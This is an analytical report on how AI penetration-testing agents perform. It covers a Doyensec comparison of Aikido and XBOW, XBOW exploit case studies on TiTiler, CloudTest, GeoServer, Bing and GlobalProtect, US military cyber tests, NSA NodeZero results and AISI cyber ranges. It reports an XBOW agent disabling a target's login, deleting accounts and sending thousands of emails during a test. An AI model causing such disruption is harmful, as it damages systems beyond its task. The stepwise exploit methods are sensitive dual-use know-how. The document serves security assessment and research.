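Vendors rarely allow a direct comparison, but in the spring of 2026 the security consultancy Doyensec bought standard tests from Aikido and XBOW at $4,000 each. For *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer picked two applications at random from a list of 442 open-source ones: Fider, which collects feedback from a product's users, and Photoview, which displays photo galleries. Both agents had the source code and a live copy of each application, and Doyensec's staff checked every finding by hand. Aikido paid for the study, but Doyensec says Aikido had no part in collecting or presenting the results.

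| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws in Fider | 17 | 24 |
| Real flaws in Photoview | 32 | 7 |
| Real flaws in total | 49 | 31 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |

The low number of false alarms is impressive and supports what both companies say about validation, but each agent appears to have missed many flaws that the other found. Aikido reported 49 findings and XBOW 31, and Carettoni and Trummer identified only seven that the two had in common. Together the agents therefore reported 73 different findings, of which Aikido had 67% and XBOW 42%. Their shares of all the flaws present would be lower if both agents had missed others, which Carettoni and Trummer did not try to count. The shares would be higher if some of the unmatched findings had the same underlying cause, as Carettoni and Trummer suspected.

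The most serious flaw in Fider let a stranger take over accounts without logging in. Aikido found it, and none of XBOW's findings matched it. Two applications are too few to show that Aikido's agent is better, especially as XBOW did best on one of them. The small overlap in findings is better evidence that a single test by a capable agent misses a good deal. This is a problem for a defender who relies on one product and for an attacker who needs a way into one particular system.

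XBOW was at a disadvantage in looking for access-control flaws because it could not accept logins for several users. Doyensec gave it a single administrator's account, which already had permission to do nearly everything, while Aikido had an administrator's account and an ordinary user's account to compare.

Both agents often overrated the severity of the flaws they found. Doyensec changed about three in ten of their ratings, nearly always lowering them, often because the exposed data was not sensitive. An agent needs to understand an application's purpose to judge whether its data is sensitive, so this is further evidence for Prins's explanation.

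The tests also disturbed the targets. XBOW's agent switched off Fider's login method and deleted the account it was using, and Doyensec had to block parts of the application before the test could continue. The server stopped responding twice, probably because it had run out of resources. By then the database had over 4,000 entries to clear out, and Fider had sent more than 4,800 emails. Doyensec could restart the test, but an intruder who caused this much disruption on a monitored network would probably lose access.

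## Published cases of internet-facing products broken by agents

Case reports follow one attack from the first request to the result, so they show how an agent gets into a system and what it can do there better than counts of flaws do. Most of the detailed ones come from XBOW's blog, where the company set out in June 2025 to describe some of its "favorite" discoveries. These reports show roughly the best that XBOW's agents could do at the time, but not how often they did that well.

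### A 48-step search

TiTiler is an open-source program that turns satellite images and other geographic data into map tiles. In mid-2025 XBOW attacked a copy belonging to an unnamed organisation on HackerOne. *Another Byte Bites the Dust* (Muñoz, 2025) describes how the agent took 48 steps to find a way to read files on the server.

The agent had to find a server-side request forgery vulnerability and prove it by retrieving a flag from a web page named in its instructions.

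TiTiler's front page refused the agent's request, so the agent tried other common addresses and found a file listing all the application's functions. Many of them accepted the web address of an image. The agent gave one the address of a server that XBOW controlled, and TiTiler contacted it, which confirmed the request forgery. But the forgery was "blind", meaning that TiTiler fetched pages without showing the agent their contents. When the agent requested the page with the flag, TiTiler returned an error because the page was not an image.

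The error messages did reveal that TiTiler opened images with GDAL, a widely used library for geographic data. GDAL accepts a small text file that describes an image by pointing to other files. The agent wrote a description that pointed to the flag's page, and TiTiler accepted it but still didn't show the page's contents. From step 21 the agent tried GDAL's other ways of opening files, program code hidden in the description, and an XML external entity attack, but none worked.

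At step 41 the agent rewrote its description so that GDAL would treat the flag's page as raw pixels. Computers store each character of simple text as a number from 0 to 255, just as they store the brightness of a grey pixel. TiTiler returned a picture 64 pixels wide and one pixel high, in which each pixel stood for one character.

The agent's first attempt to decode the picture produced nonsense, because the image format had stored each pixel as the difference from the one before. The first four values were 60, 44, 12 and 249. Keeping a running total, and subtracting 256 whenever it passes 255, gives 60, 104, 116 and 109, the character codes for "<htm", the beginning of a web page. The agent asked for a wider picture and found the flag. XBOW's coordinating program then had the agent try a file on the server itself, and the same method worked. HackerOne rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out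 of 10.

In a parallel run, XBOW found the flaw again. This time the agent had TiTiler calculate statistics for the disguised page, which revealed which characters it contained but not their order. The agent then asked about one character at a time. It took 32 rounds and less than 14 minutes, and read the final page's 68 characters in about 22 seconds.

Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks*, calls the longer run a 48-step exploit chain. Many of those steps were exploration or failed attempts, and the finished attack needs only about four: write the description, have TiTiler fetch it, save the picture and decode it. If an attack needed 48 successes in a row, and each step had a 95% chance of working, it would succeed only about 9% of the time (0.95⁴⁸). An agent that is searching loses only time when a step fails, at least on a website where nobody reacts to failures. Ziegler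 acknowledges that XBOW works within limited penetration tests and does not carry out full attacks that continue through a network.

The case is good evidence that an agent can recover from repeated failures and combine knowledge of web security, map data and image formats. It is weaker evidence that agents find unknown dangers, because GDAL's security guidance had covered the behaviour since September 2024. TiTiler's maintainers declined to fix the problem because it originated in GDAL. XBOW's *From Discovery to Disclosure*, its list of 58 publicly disclosed flaws, also includes a file-reading flaw in another mapping program's handling of the same kind of description.

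### Running commands through a formula

XBOW also got TiTiler to run commands, which is more serious than reading files. TiTiler lets users enter a formula for combining the colour bands of an image, such as dividing one band by another. *Beyond the Bands* (Muñoz, 2025) reports that the agent suspected TiTiler might run the formula as program code. Its first tests failed because TiTiler checked the image before it read the formula, so the agent made a valid 111-byte image and tried again.

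The agent then tested a long list of formulas. Most of the errors were unhelpful, but one concerned the type of the result, which meant that TiTiler had run the code that produced it. The agent then wrote a formula that ran a system command and put its output in an error message. The whole search took fewer than 32 rounds and 12 minutes.

XBOW's staff later traced the problem to numexpr, a library for evaluating formulas, whose flaw had been public since 2023. The agent had guessed at one point that TiTiler might be using an old version of numexpr. The commands ran under an account whose name begins with "sbx", which suggests a sandbox, a restricted area meant to contain such attacks. If so, an intruder would still have had to escape it to reach the rest of the network.

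### XML flaws in CloudTest and GeoServer

XBOW found XML external entity flaws, which expose a server's private files, in two other products. One was Akamai CloudTest, a tool for testing how websites cope with heavy traffic. *CVE-2025-49493* (Jurado, 2025) reports that XBOW found a service in CloudTest that used SOAP, an old method for exchanging XML messages between programs. An error message showed that the server had tried to open one of its own system files.

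The agent still had to get the private file's contents out, and several methods failed. Eventually it made the server fetch further instructions from a machine that XBOW controlled, then report an error that quoted the file. Jurado concedes that the flaw was not complex to exploit. Search engines for internet-connected devices showed many exposed copies of CloudTest. CrowdSec's *CloudTest* (2025) lists 116 internet addresses from which attackers exploited the flaw, the first in August 2025, about five weeks after XBOW's post.

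GeoServer, an open-source program for publishing maps, had a similar flaw in the function that draws a map on request. An attacker needs no account to exploit the flaw, and OSV's *CVE-2025-58360* (2025) rates its severity at 8.2. Arghire's *Recent GeoServer Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (2025) reports that attackers were exploiting this flaw too by December 2025.

As on HackerOne, a person checked the finding before XBOW submitted it, according to a disclaimer in the GeoServer advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-fjf5-xgmq-5525* (2025). XBOW was also the first to report an earlier GeoServer flaw of the same class. But in GCVE's *GHSA-jj54-8f66-c5pc*, the project credits that flaw's resolution to a person who reported it later and was patient with the developers.

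A flaw in a public map server can give an attacker a foothold in a government network. In July 2024, intruders exploited another GeoServer flaw, unconnected with XBOW, to enter the network of a US federal civilian agency through a public GeoServer. They set up lasting access, then used the same flaw on a second GeoServer, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Federal Agency Compromised Via GeoServer Exploit, CISA Reveals* (2025). The agency's own lapses had made the intruders' work easier. CISA (2025) found that it had been slow to fix known flaws, had never exercised its response plan and did not review its security alerts continuously.

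### Microsoft's own servers

In March 2026 Microsoft credited XBOW with finding CVE-2026-21536, a remote code execution flaw in its Devices Pricing Program. The flaw arose because outsiders could upload files that the server would then run. Ben McCarthy of the security company Immersive told Krebs on Security (2026) that the discovery showed AI agents could find critical flaws without source code.

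The flaw's CVSS rating of 9.8 out of 10 measures how dangerous it was, not how hard it was to find. CVSS gives higher scores to flaws that are easy to exploit and require no account. GCVE (2026) marks the program as a service that only Microsoft hosts, so no other organisation had a copy that could be attacked. Microsoft fixed the flaw without customers having to do anything.

XBOW has not published the agent's reasoning in that case, but it has for two flaws in Bing's image search with the same rating. It withheld the details of those flaws in April at Microsoft's request, as Waisman (2026) explains in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW*. XBOW's *A Shell Is Worth a Thousand Images* describes how the attack began with a feature that fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. After one test produced a server error, the agent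 investigated what happened to a file after Bing fetched it.

Bing returned little information, so the agent had to work from whether each test file succeeded, failed or caused a further outgoing request. It first ruled out XML external entities. It then inferred that Bing passed the files to a converter like ImageMagick, a common image-processing program, and worked out which of its features were switched on. Finally, it used a specially made drawing to make the converter run commands, which had the highest privileges on both Windows and Linux servers.

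This search is more impressive than the one in CloudTest because the agent had so little feedback. But the underlying weakness was old, and XBOW compares it to a well-known 2016 attack on ImageMagick. XBOW says that no human was in the loop. However, its validator expected replies from Linux and nearly rejected the successful attacks on Windows servers, and XBOW does not say whether a person or an agent corrected the validator.

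### What these applications have in common

All of these applications responded to requests from users without an account, although some of the other flaws XBOW has published, including the one in Apache Druid, require an ordinary login. These applications also responded quickly, and a failed request usually did no lasting harm, so an agent could test many variations in a few seconds. All except Bing returned detailed error messages, which helped the agent correct its mistakes and sometimes contained the stolen data.

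Many of the flaws were in old features or third-party components. Seven of the 58 on XBOW's list are in mapping software, which has to support many file formats and often fetches data from elsewhere. This pattern partly reflects what XBOW can publish. Muñoz could describe the attacks on TiTiler without naming the organisation because the software is open source, whereas a flaw in a company's own website may never become public. XBOW also encountered systems up to 30 years old and staging copies, which developers use to try out changes, but it does not say that any of the targets described here was a staging copy.

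The servers in these cases could also connect to the internet. In TiTiler, CloudTest and Bing, the agent needed the target to contact a machine that XBOW controlled, either to collect a file or to send back proof. XBOW advises owners to restrict such connections from servers that process images. These particular methods would have failed on a network that allowed no outgoing connections, even with the same flaws present.

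At least one published case comes from an attacker's own records. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from May 2026 in which an agent running on a DeepSeek model identified a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent downloaded a public exploit and tried to use it. The target was again an internet-facing application, but the method took far less skill than those in XBOW's best cases. A single session can't show what is typical of attackers, but it is a reminder that they can also rely on flaws other people have found.

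### VPN gateways and other perimeter devices

Perimeter devices, such as the VPN gateways that staff use to connect from outside, sit between the internet and an internal network. Governments and armed forces use them too. An attacker who takes one over may gain a foothold in the network behind it, whereas a flaw in an ordinary web application often exposes only that application's data.

XBOW's best-known finding in this category was CVE-2025-0133, a flaw in GlobalProtect, a VPN product from Palo Alto Networks. The flaw was reflected cross-site scripting, so XBOW's figure of more than 2,000 affected hosts does not mean that the agent could enter 2,000 networks.

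Muñoz (2025), in *Breaking the Shield*, describes how XBOW's agent tried the login page without success, then recalled other GlobalProtect addresses from its training data. One returned a single line that never seemed to change. Muñoz would probably have given up on it, but the agent tried a list of plausible inputs and found one that the page repeated without filtering. Because the page was XML, ordinary scripts had no effect. The agent eventually put its script inside SVG, an image format that is also valid XML, and the browser ran it. It then found the same weakness in a second input and on another page. When Palo Alto Networks released rules to block the attack, the agent got past them within minutes.

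But the effect was modest. According to Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2025-0133 PAN-OS*, a user has to click on a malicious link, and the attacker cannot change anything on the portal or gateway. The main danger is that a convincing link could trick users into giving away their passwords. The company rates the flaw's severity as low, or medium for customers who have turned on Clientless VPN. Stolen passwords might still let an attacker into the network, but XBOW did not demonstrate that step.

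Perimeter devices do have much worse flaws. In 2026 attackers exploited one in Palo Alto Networks firewalls that gave them complete control without an account, and Security Unlocked reports that they were probably aligned with China. AI has also helped to find serious flaws of this kind:

| Product | How AI contributed | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalProtect | A researcher analysed the compiled software with Claude Opus 4.6 over a weekend | Bypassing the login |
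| Ivanti Sentry, a gateway for mobile devices | Ivanti used language models on its own code | Running commands with full control, without an account |

ClawdBytes (2026) reports the GlobalProtect case, and Aviatrix describes the effect of the Ivanti flaw. Attackers were using that flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure, according to *How an LLM Beat Ivanti’s Own Scanners to a Critical Bug* (2026). Palo Alto Networks also used Anthropic's Mythos to search its own source code, and in May 2026 it fixed a set of flaws found partly through that search (ON2IT, *AI just found the bugs. We just patched yours*, 2026).

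No agent in these cases took over a gateway by itself from outside. People chose the product and gave the model source code or a copy of the software. XBOW came closest with a flaw in the Exim mail server that lets a stranger run code on servers with certain encryption settings, but Exim's source code is public.

This is a weaker demonstration of autonomy, but it may be closer to how a state would prepare an attack. A state can often buy the same gateway its opponent uses and search it for vulnerabilities in private, where failed attempts alert nobody. It would then need to send only the finished exploit to the opponent's gateway.

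## Security tests of military networks and weapon systems

Armed forces publish much less about their weaknesses than software companies do. The United States is a partial exception. It invites outsiders to attack its public systems and releases unclassified summaries of how its own testers fare against command networks and weapons. Most of the public evidence is therefore American, and in most of the tests people carried out the attacks.

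### Bounties and the disclosure programme

Hack the Pentagon covered only public websites in 2016, but the armed services soon ran their own bounties, including Hack the Marine Corps and Hack the Air Force 2.0. According to Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon*, the owner of a military system applied for a bounty, and hackers signed up through a company such as HackerOne, Synack or Bugcrowd and had a fixed period to find flaws. The U.S. Digital Service (USDS) gives totals for the bounties but doesn't separate flaws in public websites from flaws in internal systems.

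The future of these paid bounties is uncertain. The Pentagon has dissolved the Defense Digital Service and moved Hack the Pentagon to its cyber crime centre, DC3. In its annual report for 2025, DC3 says it has asked for money in the budget plan for fiscal 2028 to run the bounties.

The unpaid disclosure programme is much larger. It opened in November 2016 and covered only websites until 2021, when the defense secretary widened its scope, according to DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program Annual Report*. By February 2026 it had received 58,981 reports. DC3's *VDP BugBytes* (2026), a monthly bulletin, counts 31,835 of them, or 54%, as actionable.

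Few of the reports describe serious flaws. DC3 rated about 4% of them critical or high in February 2026 and found that 61% needed no action. In July 2025 the figures were 4% and 50%, according to DC3's *VDP BugBytes* (2025). Between 8% and 10% of the actionable reports in those two months were therefore critical or high, compared with 32% of valid findings across HackerOne in early 2026. DC3 may grade more strictly than other owners, outsiders may already have found the worst flaws, or the military may keep little of value on its public systems.

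These DC3 bulletins do not break down flaws by class, but they do give examples. The July 2025 bulletin highlighted a flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway product, and the February 2026 bulletin described leftover database files that may have exposed personal information. DC3 also runs a disclosure programme for defence contractors. The most common classes of flaw in that programme in 2025 were insecure design, information disclosure, cross-site scripting, open redirects and improper authorization, according to DC3's *Myte Byte*. The programme is small, with 231 reports that year, 128 of them actionable. In an earlier one-year pilot, 41 contractors received 1,015 reports and confirmed 401, according to PubKGroup's *Defense Completes First Year-Long Contractor Bug-Hunting Session*.

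DC3's figures do not separate AI agents' reports from people's, so we can't tell from them whether an agent has ever reported a flaw to the Pentagon. It would not be surprising if one had, since XBOW sent many of its reports to unpaid programmes. But the military programme has not had the surge in reports that AI brought to HackerOne as a whole. It received 7,349 reports in 2022, according to SC Media's *Vulnerability reports to DoD reach 50K*, and 4,456 in 2025. Its running total grew by 2,219 between the bulletins of July 2025 and February 2026, or 317 a month, compared with 412 a month in the first seven months of 2025.

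The number of vulnerability reports depends heavily on how many people are looking. According to The Record, monthly reports rose from about 300 before the pandemic to 2,000 in fiscal 2021, when hackers were stuck at home, and then fell back. The recent decline is therefore weak evidence about the security of military systems.

DC3 lists weapon systems among the things the programme helps to protect, but few weapons are publicly accessible.

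### GAO's review of weapon tests

The military's own testers have much more direct access to weapons. The fullest public account of what they find is still *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO reviewed reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon had tested late in their development, between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all of these weapons had flaws that could have stopped them from carrying out their missions.

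The testers rarely needed advanced methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up online. Another system sent internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's name and password. AI agents are good at exploiting weaknesses like these, as XBOW found with default passwords in its Docker Hub tests.

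Once inside, teams could often move through a system until they controlled part or all of it. A two-person team got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could see what the operators saw and interfere with the system. A third team displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

Scanning alone caused parts of some systems to shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons. Such fragility would help an attacker who wanted to cause immediate disruption but hinder one who needed to prepare a strike in secret.

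Defenders often failed to notice the testers. One team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately noisy. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed anyway. One intrusion detector detected the testers' activity, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it.

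### What access GAO's testers had

The Pentagon distinguishes three kinds of attacker by the access they start with. An *insider* has an account and physical access to at least part of the system. A *near-sider* has physical access but no account, like a visitor on a tour of a warship. A *remote user* has neither. GAO describes one weapon system that adequately kept out remote users but not insiders or near-siders.

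For most of its examples, GAO does not say where the testers started. The two-person team that gained access within an hour may have started at a keyboard on board or on a distant network, and the result would mean something very different in each case.

Staff from one weapons programme told GAO that the tests were unrealistic because testers received more information and access than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA) disagreed, arguing that a real enemy has more time and money than a test team and that the extra access makes up for the difference. Most tests last from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Their argument is reasonable if the purpose is to find flaws before an enemy does. But a test that gives testers this access can't show whether an enemy would obtain it, or how long that would take.

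In other ways the tests were easier on the weapons than a war would be. Testers generally did not test industrial control systems, which a ship may use to run its engines. In one test they could not attack a contractor's corporate network, even though the weapon relied on it. In another they were not allowed to attack through classified networks. In several cases they had to limit or simulate a weapon's connections to other systems. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a small part of the flaws.

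Programme staff often took comfort in their weapons having no direct internet connection. GAO pointed out that weapons have other inputs, such as radio and radar receivers. A weapon may also exchange data with a less protected system.

These findings are old, and GAO warned that developers may fix a flaw before a weapon enters service. But there is reason to expect many flaws to last. One programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and testers used the same flaws to take control again. Staff on another programme were supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but testing a fix properly could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only when they return to particular locations. Until about 2014, many in the Pentagon did not think cybersecurity applied to weapons, so GAO expected an entire generation of weapons to have been designed without adequate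 protection.

### Red teams on command networks

More recent evidence comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office that judges whether weapons and military units can do their jobs in realistic conditions. It also pays for teams of testers, called *red teams*, to attack working networks as an enemy would during exercises at the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces.

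The red teams had more trouble entering these networks in fiscal 2018 than before, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD’s Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon’s Cybersecurity Posture*, though DOT&E estimated that defences were not improving faster than attackers were. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* warned the following year of a widening gap between its red teams and the hackers of hostile states. In fiscal 2022 DOT&E agreed that defenders should assume an enemy has already broken in, and said that years of its own work justified the assumption.

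DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* covers its fiscal 2023 assessments of nine combatant commands and four armed services. DOT&E found that most had effective outer defences and that several commands had become better at detecting intruders quickly. Defenders stopped the red teams before they reached their goals more often than in earlier years. But red teams that got past the outer defences generally succeeded, at the expense of the mission the command was practising.

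Red teams sometimes began an exercise with access to the network. Exercises and tests last only a week or two, so DOT&E also uses teams that stay on military networks for longer. These teams search quietly for weaknesses, obtain higher privileges and move from machine to machine, then hand their access to the red team in the exercise. This is a fair imitation of a patient state attacker, but an exercise that starts with such access measures how much damage an intruder can do, not how hard it is to break in.

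DOT&E expects a persistent enemy to get through any outer defence, given enough time. This is an expert judgement based on many tests, but the office has not published how long its own teams needed to get in, how many attempts failed or how often defenders caught the teams on the way in.

The Pentagon's main response is *zero trust*, an approach that checks users and devices continually instead of trusting everything inside the network. DOT&E saw benefits, including some well-defended enclaves, where commands had adopted parts of it, but by fiscal 2023 had not seen a complete version anywhere. Weapons will take longer; according to Breaking Defense (2025), the Pentagon aims to establish zero trust for them by 2035.

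### Ways around segmentation

The military moves data between networks with different classification levels through *cross-domain solutions*, which combine hardware and software to control the transfer. A flaw in one could give an intruder a path between otherwise separate networks. After reviewing how the military used these systems in fiscal 2023, DOT&E decided they needed further testing and added them to the list of programmes it oversees.

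Attackers can also hide malicious data in a radio signal that a weapon is built to receive, which works even if the weapon has no internet connection. DOT&E reported that fairly simple attacks of this kind critically disrupted missions in fiscal 2023. Its testers also developed ways to reproduce the effects safely in aircraft flying during exercises, focusing on the transponders that help forces tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

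These results weaken the assumption that an air gap keeps attackers out. But an attacker needs a transmitter within range and detailed knowledge of the receiver, and an agent that has learned to test websites starts with neither.

There is very little public evidence about nuclear command networks, the networks that matter most to a country's ability to retaliate. DOT&E has worked with US Strategic Command to assess them but has published no results on how they withstood attack. It described them as a complicated mix of old and new systems, which are hard to test because the military can't easily take them out of normal use. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems so that red teams could attack the copy instead.

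An enemy with enough information could also try to build such a copy. DOT&E had to validate its own, even though it could consult the people who run the originals.

### The latest weapon tests

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. The office judged the survivability of 12 systems, meaning their ability to keep working under enemy attack. It found six survivable, four not survivable and two partly survivable, and blamed the shortfalls mainly on cyber vulnerabilities. Over the previous nine years, it had found 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable.

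This may be an improvement, but 12 systems are too few to tell. Even if each system still had a 30% chance of passing, six or more of the 12 would pass about one time in eight. The office also tests different weapons every year, and "survivable" covers physical and electronic attacks as well as cyber ones.

Of 26 evaluations that year, DOT&E considered the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. Testers were repeatedly unable to attack certain networks or components. In the September 2025 test of the combat system on the destroyer *Frank E. Petersen Jr.*, for example, they tested the electronic warfare equipment only with boundary scans.

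The results of the more thorough tests are usually classified. In May 2025 the Navy ran a first cyber test of LRASM, a long-range anti-ship missile, and planned a second in which testers would act as an enemy. DOT&E will report the outcome in a classified document. DOT&E had too little data to judge the resilience of the system Cyber Command uses to conduct cyber operations.

Outsiders may learn less about these tests in future. In June 2026 GAO published an audit of DOT&E after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered changes to the office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office lost staff, developed gaps in expertise and removed 90 programmes from its oversight list. Some had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Breaking Defense reports 173 weapons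 on the list in May 2025, but DOT&E gives the same number for the end of September, so it is unclear whether 173 is the total before or after the cuts.

DOT&E had trouble keeping up even before this. It wrote in its fiscal 2023 report that red teams had lost many experienced members and would need years to recover. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that a year later the office still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for testing weapons against new threats, including cyber ones. A bad test result is therefore stronger evidence that a system is insecure than a good result is that it is secure against a state with advanced AI.

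### An F-15 component and a satellite

The Air Force has occasionally let outsiders handle weapon-system equipment. In August 2019 it brought a data-download station for the F-15 fighter to a hotel suite near the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The station collects video and sensor data from the aircraft in flight. The Washington Post's *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019) reports that seven vetted hackers spent two days on it and found many serious flaws, which an attacker could have used to shut the station down completely.

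Some coverage overstated the test's results. The National Interest's *How to Kill an F-15 Eagle in Battle* reported that the hackers had gained access to an F-15 fighter, but the quoted passages describe the download station. Losing the station's data could harm a mission, but that is very different from losing control of the aircraft. The hackers also had physical access to the device, which an attacker abroad would not have.

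The cause of the flaws may matter more than the two days it took to find them. *How hackers breached an Air Force system* (Pomerleau, 2019) reports that Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition, said the hackers got in through ports and functions that manufacturers had left switched on. The Air Force had not warned its contractors about these, and the contractors often didn't know that their suppliers' parts contained them. The hackers also found flaws that the Air Force had tried and failed to fix after an earlier test by the same group. Ports and functions left switched on are common in civilian equipment too, and an agent could plausibly find them if it had the device or its software.

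Roper's enthusiasm for such tests led to Hack-A-Sat, a series of satellite-hacking contests that the Air Force and Space Force began in 2020. In the 2023 final, teams competed on Moonlighter, a small satellite in orbit. The contests showed that people can learn to attack satellite software within a limited time. But the organisers launched Moonlighter as a target and gave the teams a way to communicate with it, so the contest did not test how hard it is to reach a working military satellite through its own ground stations and encrypted links.

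### The NSA's service for contractors

The best public evidence of automated attacks on defence networks comes from the NSA, which has offered small defence contractors free tests by Horizon3.ai's NodeZero since 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* (2025) reports the first results, which Bailey Bickley of the NSA and Snehal Antani, Horizon3.ai's chief executive, presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025.

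In its first year the service spent 20,000 hours testing 200 contractors and found 50,000 vulnerabilities, an average of 100 hours and 250 vulnerabilities per contractor. The contractors fixed or mitigated more than 70% of the vulnerabilities. In 2025 the NSA planned to expand the service to 1,000 contractors.

Antani also reported that NodeZero needed a median of 13 minutes to take over a *domain*, a group of computers that share a central system of accounts. The fastest takeover took 77 seconds. Someone who controls the domain can usually control every machine in it. A typical attack combined five to seven steps, such as using a badly protected password and then a badly configured server. NodeZero stole most logins without any advanced technique, and a fifth of the first accounts it captured already belonged to domain administrators.

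At one research company, NodeZero took five minutes to reach a shared store of more than three million files, including very sensitive information about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. An attacker might use such files to understand equipment that is otherwise hard to study. Bickley said that China already targets US military suppliers to steal research and designs.

These figures probably measure what happens after a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine does not report where the tests began, but NodeZero's internal tests start from a machine on the customer's network, and the median of 13 minutes makes most sense if these tests did too. The median would then exclude the time an attacker needs to get in. Bickley said that Chinese hackers usually get in through known, unpatched flaws in internet-facing products. Many small contractors would be vulnerable to this.

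The companies are also a poor guide to the armed forces' own networks. *Fortifying the Defense Industrial Base (DIB)*, a page from Horizon3.ai, describes the service as a test of suppliers' IT systems. About 80% of the roughly 300,000 companies in the US defence industry are small businesses, and Bickley said many have few IT staff and know little about security. Horizon3.ai also has a commercial interest in promoting the service, and the NSA has not published results for each company.

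The results are also not strong evidence about AI, because NodeZero relies mainly on attacks that people have prepared. In August 2025, Antani described using AI agents in the service as something for the future. The success of a largely scripted tool suggests that many contractors are vulnerable to attackers with much less than the best AI.

### Where the testers started

The tests differ so much in starting access and time that their results can't be combined into one measure of military security.

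| Test | Where the attackers started | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | The public internet | 24 days |
| Disclosure programme, since 2016 | The public internet | No limit |
| Weapon tests reviewed by GAO, 2012–2017 | Varied, and often not published | Usually a few days to a few weeks |
| Command exercises, fiscal 2023 | Sometimes inside, with access from an earlier team | One to two weeks, plus earlier preparation |
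| F-15 download station, 2019 | Physical access to the device | Two days |
| NSA contractor service, 2024 | Probably inside the company's network | About 100 hours per company |

The tests that clearly began on the public internet targeted public systems. Those that reached command networks or weapons often began with some form of access or had no published starting point. The best exceptions are the weapon system that kept out remote users and the effective outer defences DOT&E found at most commands in fiscal 2023. Both suggest that breaking in from outside is much harder than moving around afterwards.

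The flaws inside are still real, and many are ordinary, such as weak passwords, old software and unneeded functions left on. Attackers could reach them through an insider, a contractor or a flaw in a gateway. Better AI could also shorten the search for a way in, but none of these tests was designed to measure that effect. Researchers can measure it more directly on simulated networks, where they control the starting point and can count every failed attempt.

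Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn from the military tests. GAO withheld the names of the weapons in its examples and deliberately described some of them vaguely, and DOT&E wrote a classified report on each command and service it assessed in fiscal 2023. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the weapon system that two people took control of in a day was a missile launcher or a system for ordering spare parts.

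## Experiments on whole networks

An intruder who breaks into one machine must still find the next, obtain a login or an exploit for it, and repeat these steps until they reach something valuable. Bounty hunters usually have to stop at the first machine, so we can learn little from their results about the rest of an attack. Several teams have tested these later steps directly, mostly on simulated networks and once on a live one.

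Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, builds simulated networks called *cyber ranges* to test advanced AI models. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that capture-the-flag puzzles are too simple to evaluate these models and represent defensive monitoring poorly.

### The Last Ones

In the early ranges, experts gave the machines and services a chain of deliberate flaws, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company across four subnets (separately addressed parts of a network) and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in from the internet.

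In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range. That version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports later results of 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If they were equally good and nine of their 20 runs succeeded, the newer version would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time.

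If all 32 steps were equally difficult and one failure ended the run, an agent would need a 98.4% success rate at each step to finish 60% of the time (0.984³² ≈ 0.60). That rate includes retries, because an agent could repeat a step until it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run. AISI thinks that recent models would have got further with a higher limit.

The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the agents could retry freely. AISI did not measure how noticeable the agents were. If each step carried, for example, a 5% chance of alerting someone who then shut the intruder out, only 19% of attempts would avoid detection through all 32 steps (0.95³²), and a 60% success rate would fall to about 12%.

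A run of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Anthropic had said Mythos Preview would cost five times as much. At that price, ten full runs would come to about $4,250, or roughly $700 for each of the newer version's six successes.

AISI also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. The best of them, GLM-5.2, cost an estimated $46 a run and got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. Across all of AISI's cyber tests, the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap lasts, a state whose advantage depends on a commercial model would have less than a year before its opponent could download a similar one. AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the larger jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

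### Cooling Tower

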